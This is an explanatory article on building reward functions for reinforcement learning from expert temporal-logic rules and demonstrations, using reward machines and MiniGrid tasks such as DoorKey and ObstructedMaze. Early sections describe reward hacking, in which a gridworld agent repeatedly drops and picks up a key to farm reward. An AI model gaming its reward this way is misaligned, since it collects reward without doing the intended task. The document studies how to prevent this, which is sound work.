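# Temporal logic rules from human experts as prior structure for learned reward functions

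## Learned rewards and why they need prior structure

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Someone has to write the function that produces these numbers, but people who know a task well often cannot say what the numbers should be. They can, however, state facts about the order of events, such as that a locked door opens only after someone has found the key. These facts, called temporal rules, can set the structure of a reward function, and an algorithm can then work out the numbers from an expert's demonstrations. Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li of Boston University developed this approach in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) and *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*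 (2022).

### States, policies and returns

For example, an agent might move around a small grid that contains a key, a locked door and a goal cell behind the door. A state specifies where the agent and the key are at one moment and whether the door is locked. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as stepping forward, picking up the key, dropping it or unlocking the door. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, which lasts until the task ends or time runs out.

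The agent tries to maximise its expected return. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the standard definition, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.90 to the return if it arrives after 10 steps and 0.37 if it arrives after 100. Zhou and Li define the total reward of a trajectory as the undiscounted sum of its rewards.

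### Reward at the end, reward along the way

The obvious reward for the key and the door is 1 for reaching the goal cell and 0 for everything else. Many environments use a reward of this kind by default. It specifies the task correctly but gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. Every trajectory returns 0 until the agent happens to find the key, carry it to the door, unlock the door and walk through, so an agent that fails at the last step scores the same as one that never moves. If the shortest solution takes 12 actions and the agent has 6 to choose from at each step, an agent that acts at random produces that exact sequence about once in 2.2 billion attempts (6 to the power of 12). The overall odds of success are better than this because longer solutions also work, but they fall with every further object that the task requires.

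In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish two roles of reward. It defines the task, and it can also lay "bread crumbs" that let an agent learn the task efficiently. A reward given only at the end defines the task but doesn't provide this guidance. Engineers therefore add rewards for intermediate stages, which can lead to reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without accomplishing the intended task. Zhou and Li describe the typical case, in which an agent that gets too much reward for completing one stage may keep repeating it and never go on to the next.

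Suppose the engineer gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key and 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. An agent that picks up the key and reaches the goal ten steps later has a return of 0.1 + 0.90 = 1.0. An agent that picks up and drops the key forever collects 0.1 every second step, for a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5.0. A good learning algorithm will find the second behaviour because it has the higher return.

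The engineer could subtract 0.1 from the reward whenever the agent drops the key. This removes nearly all the net reward from the loop, but it also penalizes a necessary step in some tasks. In KeyCorridor, a gridworld task from the MiniGrid collection on which Zhou and Li test their method, the agent unlocks a door and must then put the key down before it can pick up the target object. The engineer can adjust the numbers again, but each new set needs its own check for loopholes.

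### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

An alternative is to infer the numbers from someone who already performs the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations, which are trajectories produced by an expert, and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or at least likely. The classic treatment is Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

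Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give a compact statement of what counts as a solution. Describe a behaviour by a list d that records, for every pair of state and action, the discounted share of time the agent spends on it. Write r for the list of rewards for the same pairs. The expected return is then proportional to the product r·d, each reward times its share, summed over all pairs. If d_E is the expert's list, a reward r solves the problem when

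r·(d_E − d) ≥ 0 for every behaviour d that is possible in the environment.

The condition requires that no behaviour earn more than the expert's, but it does not require that any behaviour earn less. If every reward is zero, both sides are zero and the inequality holds; *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this case to explain why the problem is ill-posed. Any constant reward also works, because the shares in d always sum to 1 and all behaviours then earn the same. Any positive multiple of a solution r is also a solution, as is the sum of two solutions, so there are infinitely many. Kim and colleagues exclude the all-zero reward by requiring that the rewards be non-negative and sum to 1, but a constant reward can still meet both requirements, and it cannot distinguish the expert from anyone else.

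A reward that looks sensible but is wrong is worse for the engineer than a constant reward, which is at least easy to recognise. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for unlocking the door and nothing afterwards, and the door stays unlocked once it is open. An expert who goes straight to the key, then to the door, then to the goal is optimal under this reward, but so is an agent that unlocks the door and stands still for the rest of the episode. The demonstrations fit both this reward and the right one, yet an agent trained on this one has no reason to walk through the door. The error may also not show until the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, point out that rewards which explain the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in a new environment, so choosing among them requires a further criterion.

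More demonstrations of the same kind would not be enough to identify the reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves it undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They prove that if an expert acts with some randomness (entropy regularisation), an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the expert pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A handful of demonstrations recorded in one gridworld provides neither kind of variation.

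Practical methods therefore add a further criterion. Ng and Russell choose the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the expert's behaviour is as random as the observed averages allow. These older methods mostly build the reward as a weighted sum of hand-designed features, which limits what they can represent.

Adversarial methods drop that limit and use neural networks. The best known is GAIL, from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It trains two networks against each other. One is the agent's policy. The other is a discriminator D, a classifier that takes a pair of state and action and outputs the probability that the pair comes from an expert trajectory. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the training data: expert pairs carry the label 1, and pairs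 from the agent's current policy carry the label 0. Training pushes the discriminator to increase

E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where E stands for the average over the pairs of each kind, and it pushes the policy to decrease the same quantity. (Ho and Ermon's own formula has the labels the other way round and adds a term that keeps the policy random.) *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) breaks the procedure into a loop. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happened; the discriminator trains on the stored pairs and the expert's; then the policy takes a reinforcement learning step with a reward such as −ln(1 − D(s, a)). A pair that the discriminator rates 0.9 likely to be the expert's earns 2.3, and a pair that it rates 0.1 earns 0.1.

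This is a good way to copy behaviour and a poor way to obtain a reward function for later use. If the agent succeeds completely, its pairs and the expert's have the same distribution, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for all of them, and the reward is a constant 0.69. That is the degenerate solution again. A relative of GAIL, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018 and which Zhou and Li build on, avoids this by giving the discriminator a fixed form,

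D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

in which π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy gives to action a in state s. The network f can then serve as a reward function after training ends. An engineer still cannot inspect its weights for the key-dropping loop, and has no obvious place in it to write down that unlocking comes after finding the key. And f assigns its number to one state and one action at a time.

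### Tasks that depend on history

Such a reward function, which depends only on what is true at the current step, is called a Markov reward function. To reward only the first pick-up in the key-dropping loop, an engineer needs to know whether the agent has held the key before, but the state may be identical at the first pick-up and the fifth.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) uses a gridworld to show this problem and a different one. A robot should reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava tiles, and if it has stepped in blue water, it must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. The drying rule requires two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet. An engineer could include the whole history in the state, but then the number of states grows exponentially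 with the length of the history.

The other problem arises even when the task requires no memory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles, leaving only the task "recharge while avoiding lava", and fitted a Markov reward by maximum-entropy IRL. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised this reward avoided the lava and recharged. But when they removed the top-left recharge tile and kept the same reward and discount factor, the best path went through the lava.

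This can happen, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose recharging gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and each lava tile carries a penalty of 4. One recharge tile is 4 safe steps away. Another is 3 steps away through lava, which the robot would cross at step 2, or 8 steps away by a safe detour. After discounting, the near tile is worth 10 × 0.69⁴ = 2.27 and the lava route is worth 10 × 0.69³ − 4 × 0.69² = 1.38, so the robot takes the safe path. Without the near tile, the robot crosses the lava, because the detour is worth only 10 × 0.69⁸ = 0.51. In the original grid, the robot never had to choose between lava and a long detour, so the demonstrations could not determine how large the penalty had to be.

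Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a different discount factor would fix this instance, and a larger penalty would fix the made-up version. The lava example is therefore evidence that learned reward magnitudes are brittle, but it does not show that Markov rewards cannot express the task.

Abel and colleagues prove that stronger claim for three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they show that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks in certain environments. In one of their examples, the state is a pair of grid coordinates and the task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take each action in exactly one state. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal,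 the two actions must be equally good in each state. A policy that takes the same action in both states is then optimal too, although the task forbids it.

Such cases are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all, which bears on the missing recharge tile.

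The theorem's impossibility result holds relative to a given description of the state, so a designer who is free to add memory to that description can get around it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) objects that one type of counterexample relies on a preference between policies that behave identically in practice, and adds that later work by Abel's group resolves a counterexample by constructing a richer state. How much memory to add and who decides what it should record remain open questions.

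### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the reward machine as an answer in 2018. It is a finite automaton, with a small, fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. At every step, a labelling function identifies which events have just occurred in the environment. These events and the machine's current state determine which state it moves to next and what reward it outputs.

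Three internal states are enough for the key and the door: "no key yet", "key found" and "end". When the agent picks up the key, the machine moves from "no key yet" to "key found" and gives a reward of 0.1. When the agent then reaches the goal behind the door, the machine moves to "end" and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise it stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. An agent that drops the key and picks it up again now gets no reward for the second pick-up, because the machine has left the only state in which it rewards a pick-up. The loop that was worth 5.0 is therefore worth 0.1. The running example in Toro Icarte and colleagues has the same structure, with coffee in place of the key and an office in place of the goal, and adds decorations that end the episode without reward if the agent steps on them.

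This reward is not Markov with respect to the environment state alone, because the same pick-up is rewarded on one occasion and not on the next. It becomes Markov once the agent's state includes the machine's internal state. This makes the state space at most three times as large, whereas including the complete history would make it exponentially larger. However, a reward machine can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can tell apart, so it cannot keep an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a cell.

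The engineer must also choose the reward values in a reward machine, and these matter a great deal in larger tasks. Zhou and Li drew a reward machine for KeyCorridor and gave it values that look reasonable: positive ones for opening and unlocking doors, dropping the key afterwards and picking up the target, and negative ones for closing doors and picking the key up again after the unlocking. Agents that trained on it had achieved nothing after 5 million steps. The same values worked better in a symbolic reward machine, an extension whose conditions can refer to the whole trajectory, for instance by counting events. Changing two of the eight values by 0.1 each improved the result again, and values inferred from expert demonstrations gave the best result. The comparison shows that plausible values can fail completely and that small changes matter, but Zhou and Li picked the failing values themselves,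 so it doesn't rule out that a patient engineer could find good ones.

In their approach, a person who knows the task supplies the structure: the internal states, the conditions for moving between them, and the events that deserve a reward or a penalty. The person leaves holes for the numerical values, which are learned from demonstrations. The person can also constrain these values with inequalities, for example by requiring the penalty for dropping the key to be at least as large as the reward for picking it up. The person consults the temporal rules when designing the structure and choosing the inequalities. The learning algorithm receives the structure, the inequalities and the demonstrations, and never checks a trajectory against the rules.

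## Writing what a person knows as a formula over time steps

ObstructedMaze is the hardest of the three gridworld tasks on which Zhou and Li test their approach. The agent has to pick up a blue ball in a locked room. A green ball blocks each locked door, and the key to each door lies inside a grey box. Anyone who has watched a few successful episodes can state a fact about the order of events: if the agent unlocks a door of some colour, it must earlier have opened a box and found the key of that colour. With slightly shorter names, Zhou and Li write this fact as

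Unlock_C_Door@t → ∃t₁ < t. (Open_Box@t₁ ∧ Find_C_Key@(t₁+1))

### Reading the formula piece by piece

Unlock_C_Door@t is an event predicate, a yes/no test of what happens at one time step. It is true if the agent unlocks a door of colour C at step t. The labelling function computes this from the state and the action. The arrow → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ∃t₁ < t means "there is a step t₁ before t". The key appears at t₁+1 because opening the box is an action, and the agent sees an action's result only in the next state.

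The formula means that if the agent unlocks a door of colour C at step t, then at some earlier step it opened a box and, one step after that, found the key of colour C. The formula does not fix t, so by convention it is read as if "for all t" (∀t) stood in front. A trajectory therefore satisfies the rule if the formula is true at every step.

Here are two made-up trajectories with a blue door, leaving out the green ball. A dash marks a step where the agent only moves or turns.

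| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the box | – | Open_Box | Find_Blue_Key | Pick_Up_Blue_Key | – | Unlock_Blue_Door |
| Key on the floor | Open_Box | – | Find_Blue_Key | Pick_Up_Blue_Key | – | Unlock_Blue_Door |

Only step 6 needs checking in either row, because the agent unlocks nothing at any other step and an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. When the key is in the box, t₁ = 2 satisfies the rule, because the agent opened a box at step 2 and found the key at step 3. When the key is on the floor, the only candidate is t₁ = 1, which would require the agent to find the key at step 2. The agent found it at step 3, so the trajectory breaks the rule.

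This verdict depends on how the labelling function defines "find". Suppose Find_Blue_Key were true whenever the key is in view, and the key on the floor was in view from the start. It would then be true at step 2, and the trajectory would pass because the agent had opened an irrelevant box one step earlier. The formula cannot express that the key was in that box. It uses a delay of exactly one step instead, which works only if "find" means that the key has just come into view.

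A formula is first-order when its quantifiers, ∃ and ∀, range over individual things (here, time steps) and not over sets of things. The colour C has no quantifier. It is a placeholder, so in a maze with a blue door and a red door the rule is shorthand for two formulas, one per colour. Zhou and Li use a placeholder X in the same way for the position of a door. Placeholders are enough as long as the designer can list the colours and positions in advance. A quantifier over boxes or keys ("there is a box b, and b held the key") needs a richer language, such as the one *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses for rewards that depend on data.

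### Precedence, last occurrence and absence

Most of the rules that Zhou and Li write follow a few patterns. The simplest is precedence, where B happens only after A. In DoorKey, the easiest of the three tasks, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile, and one rule covers the whole order:

Reach_Goal@t → ∃t₁ < t. ∃t₂ < t₁. (Unlock_Door@t₁ ∧ Pick_Up_Key@t₂)

An informal list of steps can be more ambiguous than a formula. In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, Zhou and Li describe KeyCorridor as a chain of steps joined by arrows: open doors, pick up the key, unlock the door, drop the key, pick up the target. Reading each arrow as a precedence rule works for "unlock only after picking up the key" but fails for "drop the key only after unlocking", because the agent can drop the key whenever it likes. The agent does, however, drop the key at some point between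 unlocking the door and picking up the target. The arrow could mean either rule, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one.

Precedence is too weak when an event can happen several times. Suppose the agent picks up the key at step 4, drops it at step 6, picks it up again at step 9 and unlocks the door at step 12. Both pick-ups come before the unlocking, but a designer who wants to know which one led to it needs step 9. The pattern for this is last occurrence:

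Unlock_Door@t → ∃s < t. (Pick_Up_Key@s ∧ ∀u ∈ (s, t]. ¬Pick_Up_Key@u)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The interval (s, t] excludes s and includes t. If s = 4, the condition fails at u = 9. If s = 9, it holds, because the agent picks up no key at steps 10, 11 or 12. At most one value of s can work, because the later of two pick-ups would lie inside the interval that starts at the earlier one.

Last occurrence and precedence always give the same yes/no result here. If the agent picked up the key before step t, one of those pick-ups was the last, and it can't pick up a key at t because it takes one action per step and is unlocking at that step. But last occurrence also identifies the single step when the last pick-up happened, and a reward function needs this if it has to give credit to one particular step.

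The round bracket at s is essential. The appendix to the preprint of the 2022 paper has a square one, so that the rule for the key reads, in effect,

Unlock_C_Door@t → ∃s < t. ∀u ∈ [s, t]. (Pick_Up_C_Key@s ∧ ¬Pick_Up_C_Key@u)

The interval now includes s, and at u = s the formula requires the agent both to pick up the key and not to pick it up, which is impossible for any s. An "if … then" statement whose second half is always false is true only when its first half is false, so a trajectory satisfies the printed rule exactly when the agent never unlocks a door of that colour. An agent that stands still for the whole episode therefore satisfies the rule, while every successful expert violates it. The rule for the last time the agent dropped a ball has the same error.

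A third rule, about the ball that blocks the door, avoids the contradiction by using "all steps after s" instead of the interval. But it sets no upper limit, so the complete trajectory breaks the rule if the agent puts the ball back after unlocking the door and then picks it up again. The rule is correct when evaluated at the moment of unlocking, when the trajectory so far ends at t.

These slips probably did not harm the experiments. Zhou and Li explain in words that they mean the last time the agent did something, and a program that scans backwards from t and stops at the first pick-up will find the right step however the formula is written. The slips would matter to anyone who copied the formulas into software that checks trajectories.

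The remaining pattern is absence within an interval. To unlock the door, the agent must be holding the key, which means that it has picked the key up and not dropped it since:

Unlock_Door@t → ∃s < t. (Pick_Up_Key@s ∧ ∀u ∈ (s, t]. ¬Drop_Key@u)

Zhou and Li express a similar fact for DoorKey. If the agent drops the key at t₁ while the door is still locked, and next picks it up at t₂, then it does not unlock the door in between. Their formula again uses a closed interval, and this time the error is in the condition. If "for all" is part of the condition, as the meaning requires, the agent must pick up no key from t₁ to t₂ inclusive and also pick up the key at t₂. The condition is never true, so the rule excludes no trajectories.

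Even with the interval corrected, the rule covers only drops that are followed by a later pick-up. A trajectory in which the agent drops the key, unlocks the door without it and never touches the key again would satisfy the rule. The environment makes this trajectory impossible, and the version of the rule based on holding the key also excludes it.

### The same rules without step numbers

Temporal logic expresses the same facts without variables for time steps, using operators that refer to the present step and to steps before or after it. The version most common in reward design refers only to the present and later steps. Olivieri and colleagues give the standard definitions for a finite sequence of steps: "next φ" is true at t if φ is true at t+1, and "φ until ψ" is true at t if ψ is true at some step j ≥ t and φ is true at every step from t up to, but not including, j.

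Rules about what must have happened earlier are easier to write with operators that look back. There are three useful ones:

- Y φ ("previously") is true at t if there is a step t−1 and φ was true at it.
- O φ ("once") is true at t if φ is true at t or was true at some earlier step.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at t if ψ was true at some step j ≤ t and φ has been true at every step after j, up to and including t.

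The box-and-key rule becomes

Unlock_C_Door → O (Find_C_Key ∧ Y Open_Box)

or, in words, "if the agent is unlocking a door of colour C, then once it found the key of colour C having opened a box just before". On the trajectory with the key in the box, the part in brackets is true at step 3, so "once" is true from step 3 onwards and still true at step 6. With the key on the floor, the agent finds the key at step 3 but did not open a box at step 2. The part in brackets is never true and the rule fails at step 6.

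| Pattern | Over time steps | In past-time logic |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence: unlock only after a pick-up | Unlock@t → ∃s < t. Pick@s | Unlock → Y O Pick |
| Last occurrence of the pick-up | Unlock@t → ∃s < t. (Pick@s ∧ ∀u ∈ (s, t]. ¬Pick@u) | Unlock → (¬Pick S Pick) |
| Absence: no drop since the pick-up | Unlock@t → ∃s < t. (Pick@s ∧ ∀u ∈ (s, t]. ¬Drop@u) | Unlock → (¬Drop S Pick) |

The two lower translations rely on the agent taking one action per step, so that it can't pick up the key at the moment of unlocking. The definition of "since" leaves out step j, where ψ is true, so the interval is open at its start. Someone who writes "no pick-up since the pick-up" therefore gets the correct formula without having to specify whether the interval includes its first step. A disadvantage is that the past-time formula has no variable for that step. The first-order version has the variable s,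 which a designer can use to attach a reward to the step.

Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that the two notations have the same expressive power. For every first-order formula that has one free variable t and uses only the order of time steps and yes/no predicates of single steps, there is a temporal formula, built with "since" and "until", that is true at exactly the same steps. The reverse also holds. The theorem applies to time steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and to continuous time. The box-and-key rule can still use "+1", because "u is the step right after s" means that s < u and no step lies between them. If a formula refers only to steps up to t, the past operators are enough.

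Translating temporal logic into first-order logic is easy because each operator can be replaced by its definition. Translating in the other direction is the difficult part of the proof, and the resulting temporal formula can be enormously longer than the original. This doesn't matter for rules as short as those above.

Neither notation can express everything that a reward machine can track. Suppose a switch turns a light on and off, and the only event predicate is Press_Switch. A reward machine with two internal states can track whether the agent has pressed the switch an odd number of times. No first-order formula over the steps can express this condition for trajectories of every length, and by Kamp's theorem no temporal formula can either. The designer could avoid this limit by adding a predicate for "the light is on".

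### Checking one trajectory and reasoning about all of them

A trajectory is a finite record, so a computer can check a rule on it by trying all the possibilities. For the box-and-key rule, it compares each step t with every earlier step t₁. A trajectory of 500 steps has 124,750 such pairs. Checking for a last occurrence involves three steps at a time, which gives about 21 million combinations. In general, the number of combinations grows as the length of the trajectory raised to the number of step variables, which is manageable for short rules.

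The past-time form is much faster because it needs only one pass. For the box-and-key rule, the program stores two yes/no values: whether the agent opened a box at the previous step, and whether it has ever found the key right after opening a box. The program updates both values at each step, so 500 steps take 500 updates. It reports an error if the agent unlocks the door while the second value is still "no".

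Two yes/no values have four combinations, so this program is a finite automaton with at most four states, much like a reward machine. Olivieri and colleagues describe this conversion of a temporal formula into an automaton as the usual way to build a reward from it.

A designer may also want to know whether two rules contradict each other or whether one follows from the other. These questions concern every possible trajectory, so testing the rules on recorded trajectories can't settle them. For formulas that use only event predicates and the order of steps, an algorithm can always find the answer, although first-order formulas can take astronomically long in the worst case. When formulas can also quantify over objects or compare numbers across steps, there may be no such algorithm. For example, a formula can require a number to increase by one, decrease by one, or stay the same at the next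 step, depending on which instruction a computer program has reached. With two such numbers, a formula can describe the complete run of any program, so deciding whether some trajectory satisfies it is equivalent to deciding whether the program ever stops. No algorithm can do that for all programs.

Olivieri and colleagues warn that quantifiers and operators that look ahead at a variable's value affect decidability, or whether an algorithm can always give an answer. They use a restricted part of their logic that avoids these problems, except for any that come from the chosen kind of arithmetic or data. A designer who only evaluates simple rules on recorded trajectories doesn't face the problem.

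### Necessary steps are not enough

The box-and-key rule gives a necessary condition for unlocking the door: the agent can't unlock it without having opened a box. It does not give a sufficient condition. An agent can open the right box, see the key and walk away. That trajectory satisfies the rule, because the agent never unlocks anything. The converse would be

(Open_Box@t₁ ∧ Find_C_Key@(t₁+1)) → ∃t > t₁. Unlock_C_Door@t

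and this is false for the agent that walks away. The two formulas contain the same events in the same order, and in everyday language both might come out as "first the box, then the door".

Adding more necessary conditions doesn't produce a sufficient one. Besides the box, Zhou and Li list three things that the agent must have done before it can unlock a door in ObstructedMaze: picked up the ball in front of the door, dropped a ball, and picked up the key. An agent could do all of these and still never unlock the door. Sufficient conditions in a gridworld tend to cover a single step. For example, an agent that faces the locked door while holding the right key and uses the unlock action will unlock it.

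A designer who treats opening a box as sufficient for progress will want to reward it every time, and an agent can then collect the reward by opening boxes that have nothing to do with the door. The rule supports a weaker conclusion, that once the agent has unlocked the door, one of the boxes it opened was useful.

### Rules that no agent can break

The trajectory that broke the box-and-key rule needed a key on the floor, but in ObstructedMaze every key to a locked door starts inside a box. The agent can't unlock a door without its key, so the rule holds on every possible trajectory in the maze, whether the agent is an expert, acts at random, or never moves.

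A rule that every trajectory satisfies can't separate good behaviour from bad. If a designer used it to filter 10 expert trajectories and 1,000 from a random agent, all 1,010 would pass. Zhou and Li want a learned reward that distinguishes the expert's trajectories from others with high accuracy, but a reward of 5 for satisfying this rule would add 5 to every trajectory's total. Constant rewards have the same defect, because they solve the inverse problem without explaining anything.

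The rule is useful because of the step it identifies. When the agent unlocks a door at step t, the rule guarantees that a suitable t₁ exists, and a program can search for it. Take a longer made-up episode in ObstructedMaze:

- At step 5 the agent picks up the ball that blocks the blue door, and at step 6 it drops the ball to one side.
- At step 8 it opens a box, and at step 9 it finds the blue key.
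- It picks up the key at step 10, drops it at step 11 and picks it up again at step 12.
- At step 15 it unlocks the blue door.

The four rules, with their intervals corrected, trace the unlocking at step 15 back to the opening of the box (step 8), the last pick-up of the ball (step 5), the last pick-up of the key (step 12) and the last drop of a ball (step 6). They leave out the wasted pick-up at step 10 and the drop at step 11. The designer now knows which earlier steps made the unlocking possible, and the reward function in this task uses such steps to reward the agent after the door has opened.

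The rule contains no coordinates, so it still holds when the maze gets bigger or the rooms change places. It no longer holds if the mechanics change, for instance if someone leaves a spare key on the floor.

It is also useful to check such a rule on recorded data. If no agent can break it, a recorded trajectory that breaks it reveals a mistake in either the labelling function or the designer's understanding of the environment. One successful demonstration would have exposed the closed interval in the rule for picking up the key, because the expert unlocks a door, which makes the printed formula false. The test would miss other mistakes, such as the DoorKey rule whose condition can never be true, which would pass on any number of demonstrations.

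### Rules that hold in most situations

For KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li more cautiously describe their formulas as holding "in most situations". Under one formula, the agent has opened a door before it first picks up the key. Under another, it has opened a door before it unlocks one. The key is usually in another room, so the agent must open a door to reach it.

As long as the key lies behind a closed door, no agent can break the rule, so it can't separate good behaviour from bad. If the key lies in the room where the agent starts, an expert walks straight to it and breaks the rule, while a clumsy agent that first wanders through a door and then comes back for the key satisfies it. A filter based on the rule would then keep the clumsy trajectory and discard the expert's.

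The exceptions come from the layout, and the rule contains no information about which behaviour is better. It gives the designer reason to expect that opening doors will often help the agent find the key, but it doesn't establish that any particular door was worth opening. A reward based on the rule therefore needs a safeguard against agents that open doors just to collect the reward.

The third KeyCorridor formula requires the agent to drop the key after unlocking the door and before picking up the target. Although it appears in the same list, it is as firm as the box-and-key rule while the agent can carry only one object. A robot with two hands could break it and save a step. Whether a rule is a law or a rule of thumb therefore depends on the environment, and the formula is written the same way in both cases. A designer has to record each rule's assumptions separately, such as one key per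 door, one object in the hand or no key in the first room.

Some facts about a task concern good and bad behaviour. An expert follows the rule "Don't close a door you have just opened" and a beginner often doesn't, so the rule could help to tell them apart. Zhou and Li print nine formulas for the three tasks, and none is of this kind. They put such preferences into the inequalities on the reward values, which require, for example, that closing a door has a value of zero or less.

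## The locked door: from rules to a reward with unknown values

In DoorKey, a wall with one locked door divides a square grid. The agent and the key are on one side, and a green goal tile is on the other. The agent sees at most the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it, walls and closed doors block its view, and the objects' positions change every episode. The agent gets the default reward only when it reaches the goal tile. Zhou and Li want a reward function that also responds to the steps in between and still works when the grid grows from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. Their reward function therefore refers to events, such as unlocking the door, and never to fixed positions.

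### Two rules and a misplaced quantifier

Two facts about the order of events guide the design. One is that the agent reaches the goal only after unlocking the door, which it does only after picking up the key. The other is that the agent doesn't unlock the door between dropping the key and picking it up again. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Zhou and Li write this as

∀t ∈ [t₁, t₂]. (Drop_Key@t₁ ∧ ¬Pick_Up_Key@t ∧ Pick_Up_Key@t₂) → ∀t′ ∈ [t₁, t₂]. ¬Unlock_Door@t′

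with a note that the reward machine is in its internal state "Before Unlocking" at step t₁.

The problem is the scope of the quantifier at the front. If it covers only the condition in brackets, the condition is never true and the rule excludes nothing. But by the usual convention, a quantifier covers everything to its right, including the arrow. The formula is then a separate "if … then" claim for each step t, so a single step without a pick-up is enough to trigger the conclusion. Step t₁ is always such a step, because the agent is dropping the key then. The formula therefore does not require t₂ to be the next pick-up after the drop, and it forbids unlocking between a drop and any later pick-up.

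Suppose the agent drops the key at step 5, picks it up at step 7, unlocks the door at step 10, drops the key at step 11 and picks it up once more at step 13. The environment allows all of this. But with t₁ = 5 and t₂ = 13, the unlocking at step 10 lies inside the interval, and the trajectory breaks the rule. One reading of the printed formula is therefore too weak to exclude anything, and the other is so strong that it rejects a legitimate trajectory. The intended rule has the quantifier inside the condition and leaves out both ends of the interval. For t₁ < t₂:

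(Drop_Key@t₁ ∧ Pick_Up_Key@t₂ ∧ ∀t ∈ (t₁, t₂). ¬Pick_Up_Key@t) → ∀t′ ∈ (t₁, t₂). ¬Unlock_Door@t′

Now t₁ = 5 is paired only with t₂ = 7, and t₁ = 11 only with t₂ = 13. The agent unlocks nothing between the two times in either pair.

The corrected rule is true without the note about "Before Unlocking" if a door stays unlocked once the agent unlocks it. The note limits the rule to the part of the episode in which dropping the key matters. It also refers to the reward machine, which suggests that Zhou and Li already had the machine in mind when they wrote the rule. To check the rule on a recording without running the machine, one could replace the note with "the agent has not unlocked the door by step t₁".

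### What a symbolic reward machine consists of

Zhou and Li define a symbolic reward machine as a tuple ⟨Q, Ψ, R, δ, q₀, Acc⟩:

- Q is a set of internal states. The machine starts in q₀, and the states in Acc, called accepting states, mark the end of the task.
- Ψ is a set of predicates. Each one takes the whole trajectory so far and returns true or false.
- R is a set of reward terms. Each one takes the whole trajectory so far and returns a number.
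- δ is a set of transition rules (q, ψ, r, q′). If the machine is in state q and the guard ψ is true of the trajectory so far, the machine pays the reward r and moves to state q′.

At each step, the machine applies a rule whose guard is true. If there is none, it stays in its current state and outputs a fixed reward, normally 0. The machine is deterministic if two guards are never true at once in the same state, so each trajectory then follows a single path through the machine and produces one reward per step.

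In an ordinary reward machine, guards combine events of the current step and rewards are constants. A guard in a symbolic reward machine can also count events over the whole trajectory, which removes the limit to bounded memory. But adding the machine's internal state to the agent's state may then no longer be enough to make the reward Markov, and Zhou and Li include the entire trajectory in their formal product of machine and environment. The agent observes only the environment, not the trajectory or the machine's state, and its policy network has only the last four frames or a recurrent memory to work with.

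Reward terms and guards may also contain holes. A person or an algorithm can turn the machine into a usable reward function by putting a number in each hole, which Zhou and Li call concretizing the machine. The numbers have to satisfy the symbolic constraint, which depends on the holes but not on the trajectory, so an algorithm can check an inequality such as ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 as soon as it has proposed values, before any agent acts. A guard such as "the number of door closings times ?3, plus ?2, is greater than 0" depends on both the holes and the trajectory, so the machine has to evaluate it during the episode.

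### Building the DoorKey machine

The DoorKey machine has five holes and two working states, "Before Unlocking" and "After Unlocking". The transitions below are reconstructed from the appendix's description and from a program for the same reward in the earlier paper. The accepting state, "End", follows the pattern of the KeyCorridor machine. The published diagram may divide the transitions differently.

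| From | Guard | Reward | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Unlocking | Pick_Up_Key | ?4 | Before Unlocking |
| Before Unlocking | Drop_Key | ?5 | Before Unlocking |
| Before Unlocking | Unlock_Door | ?2 | After Unlocking |
| After Unlocking | Close_Door ∧ (#CLOSEDOOR × ?3 + ?2 > 0) | ?3 | After Unlocking |
| After Unlocking | Reach_Goal | ?1 | End |

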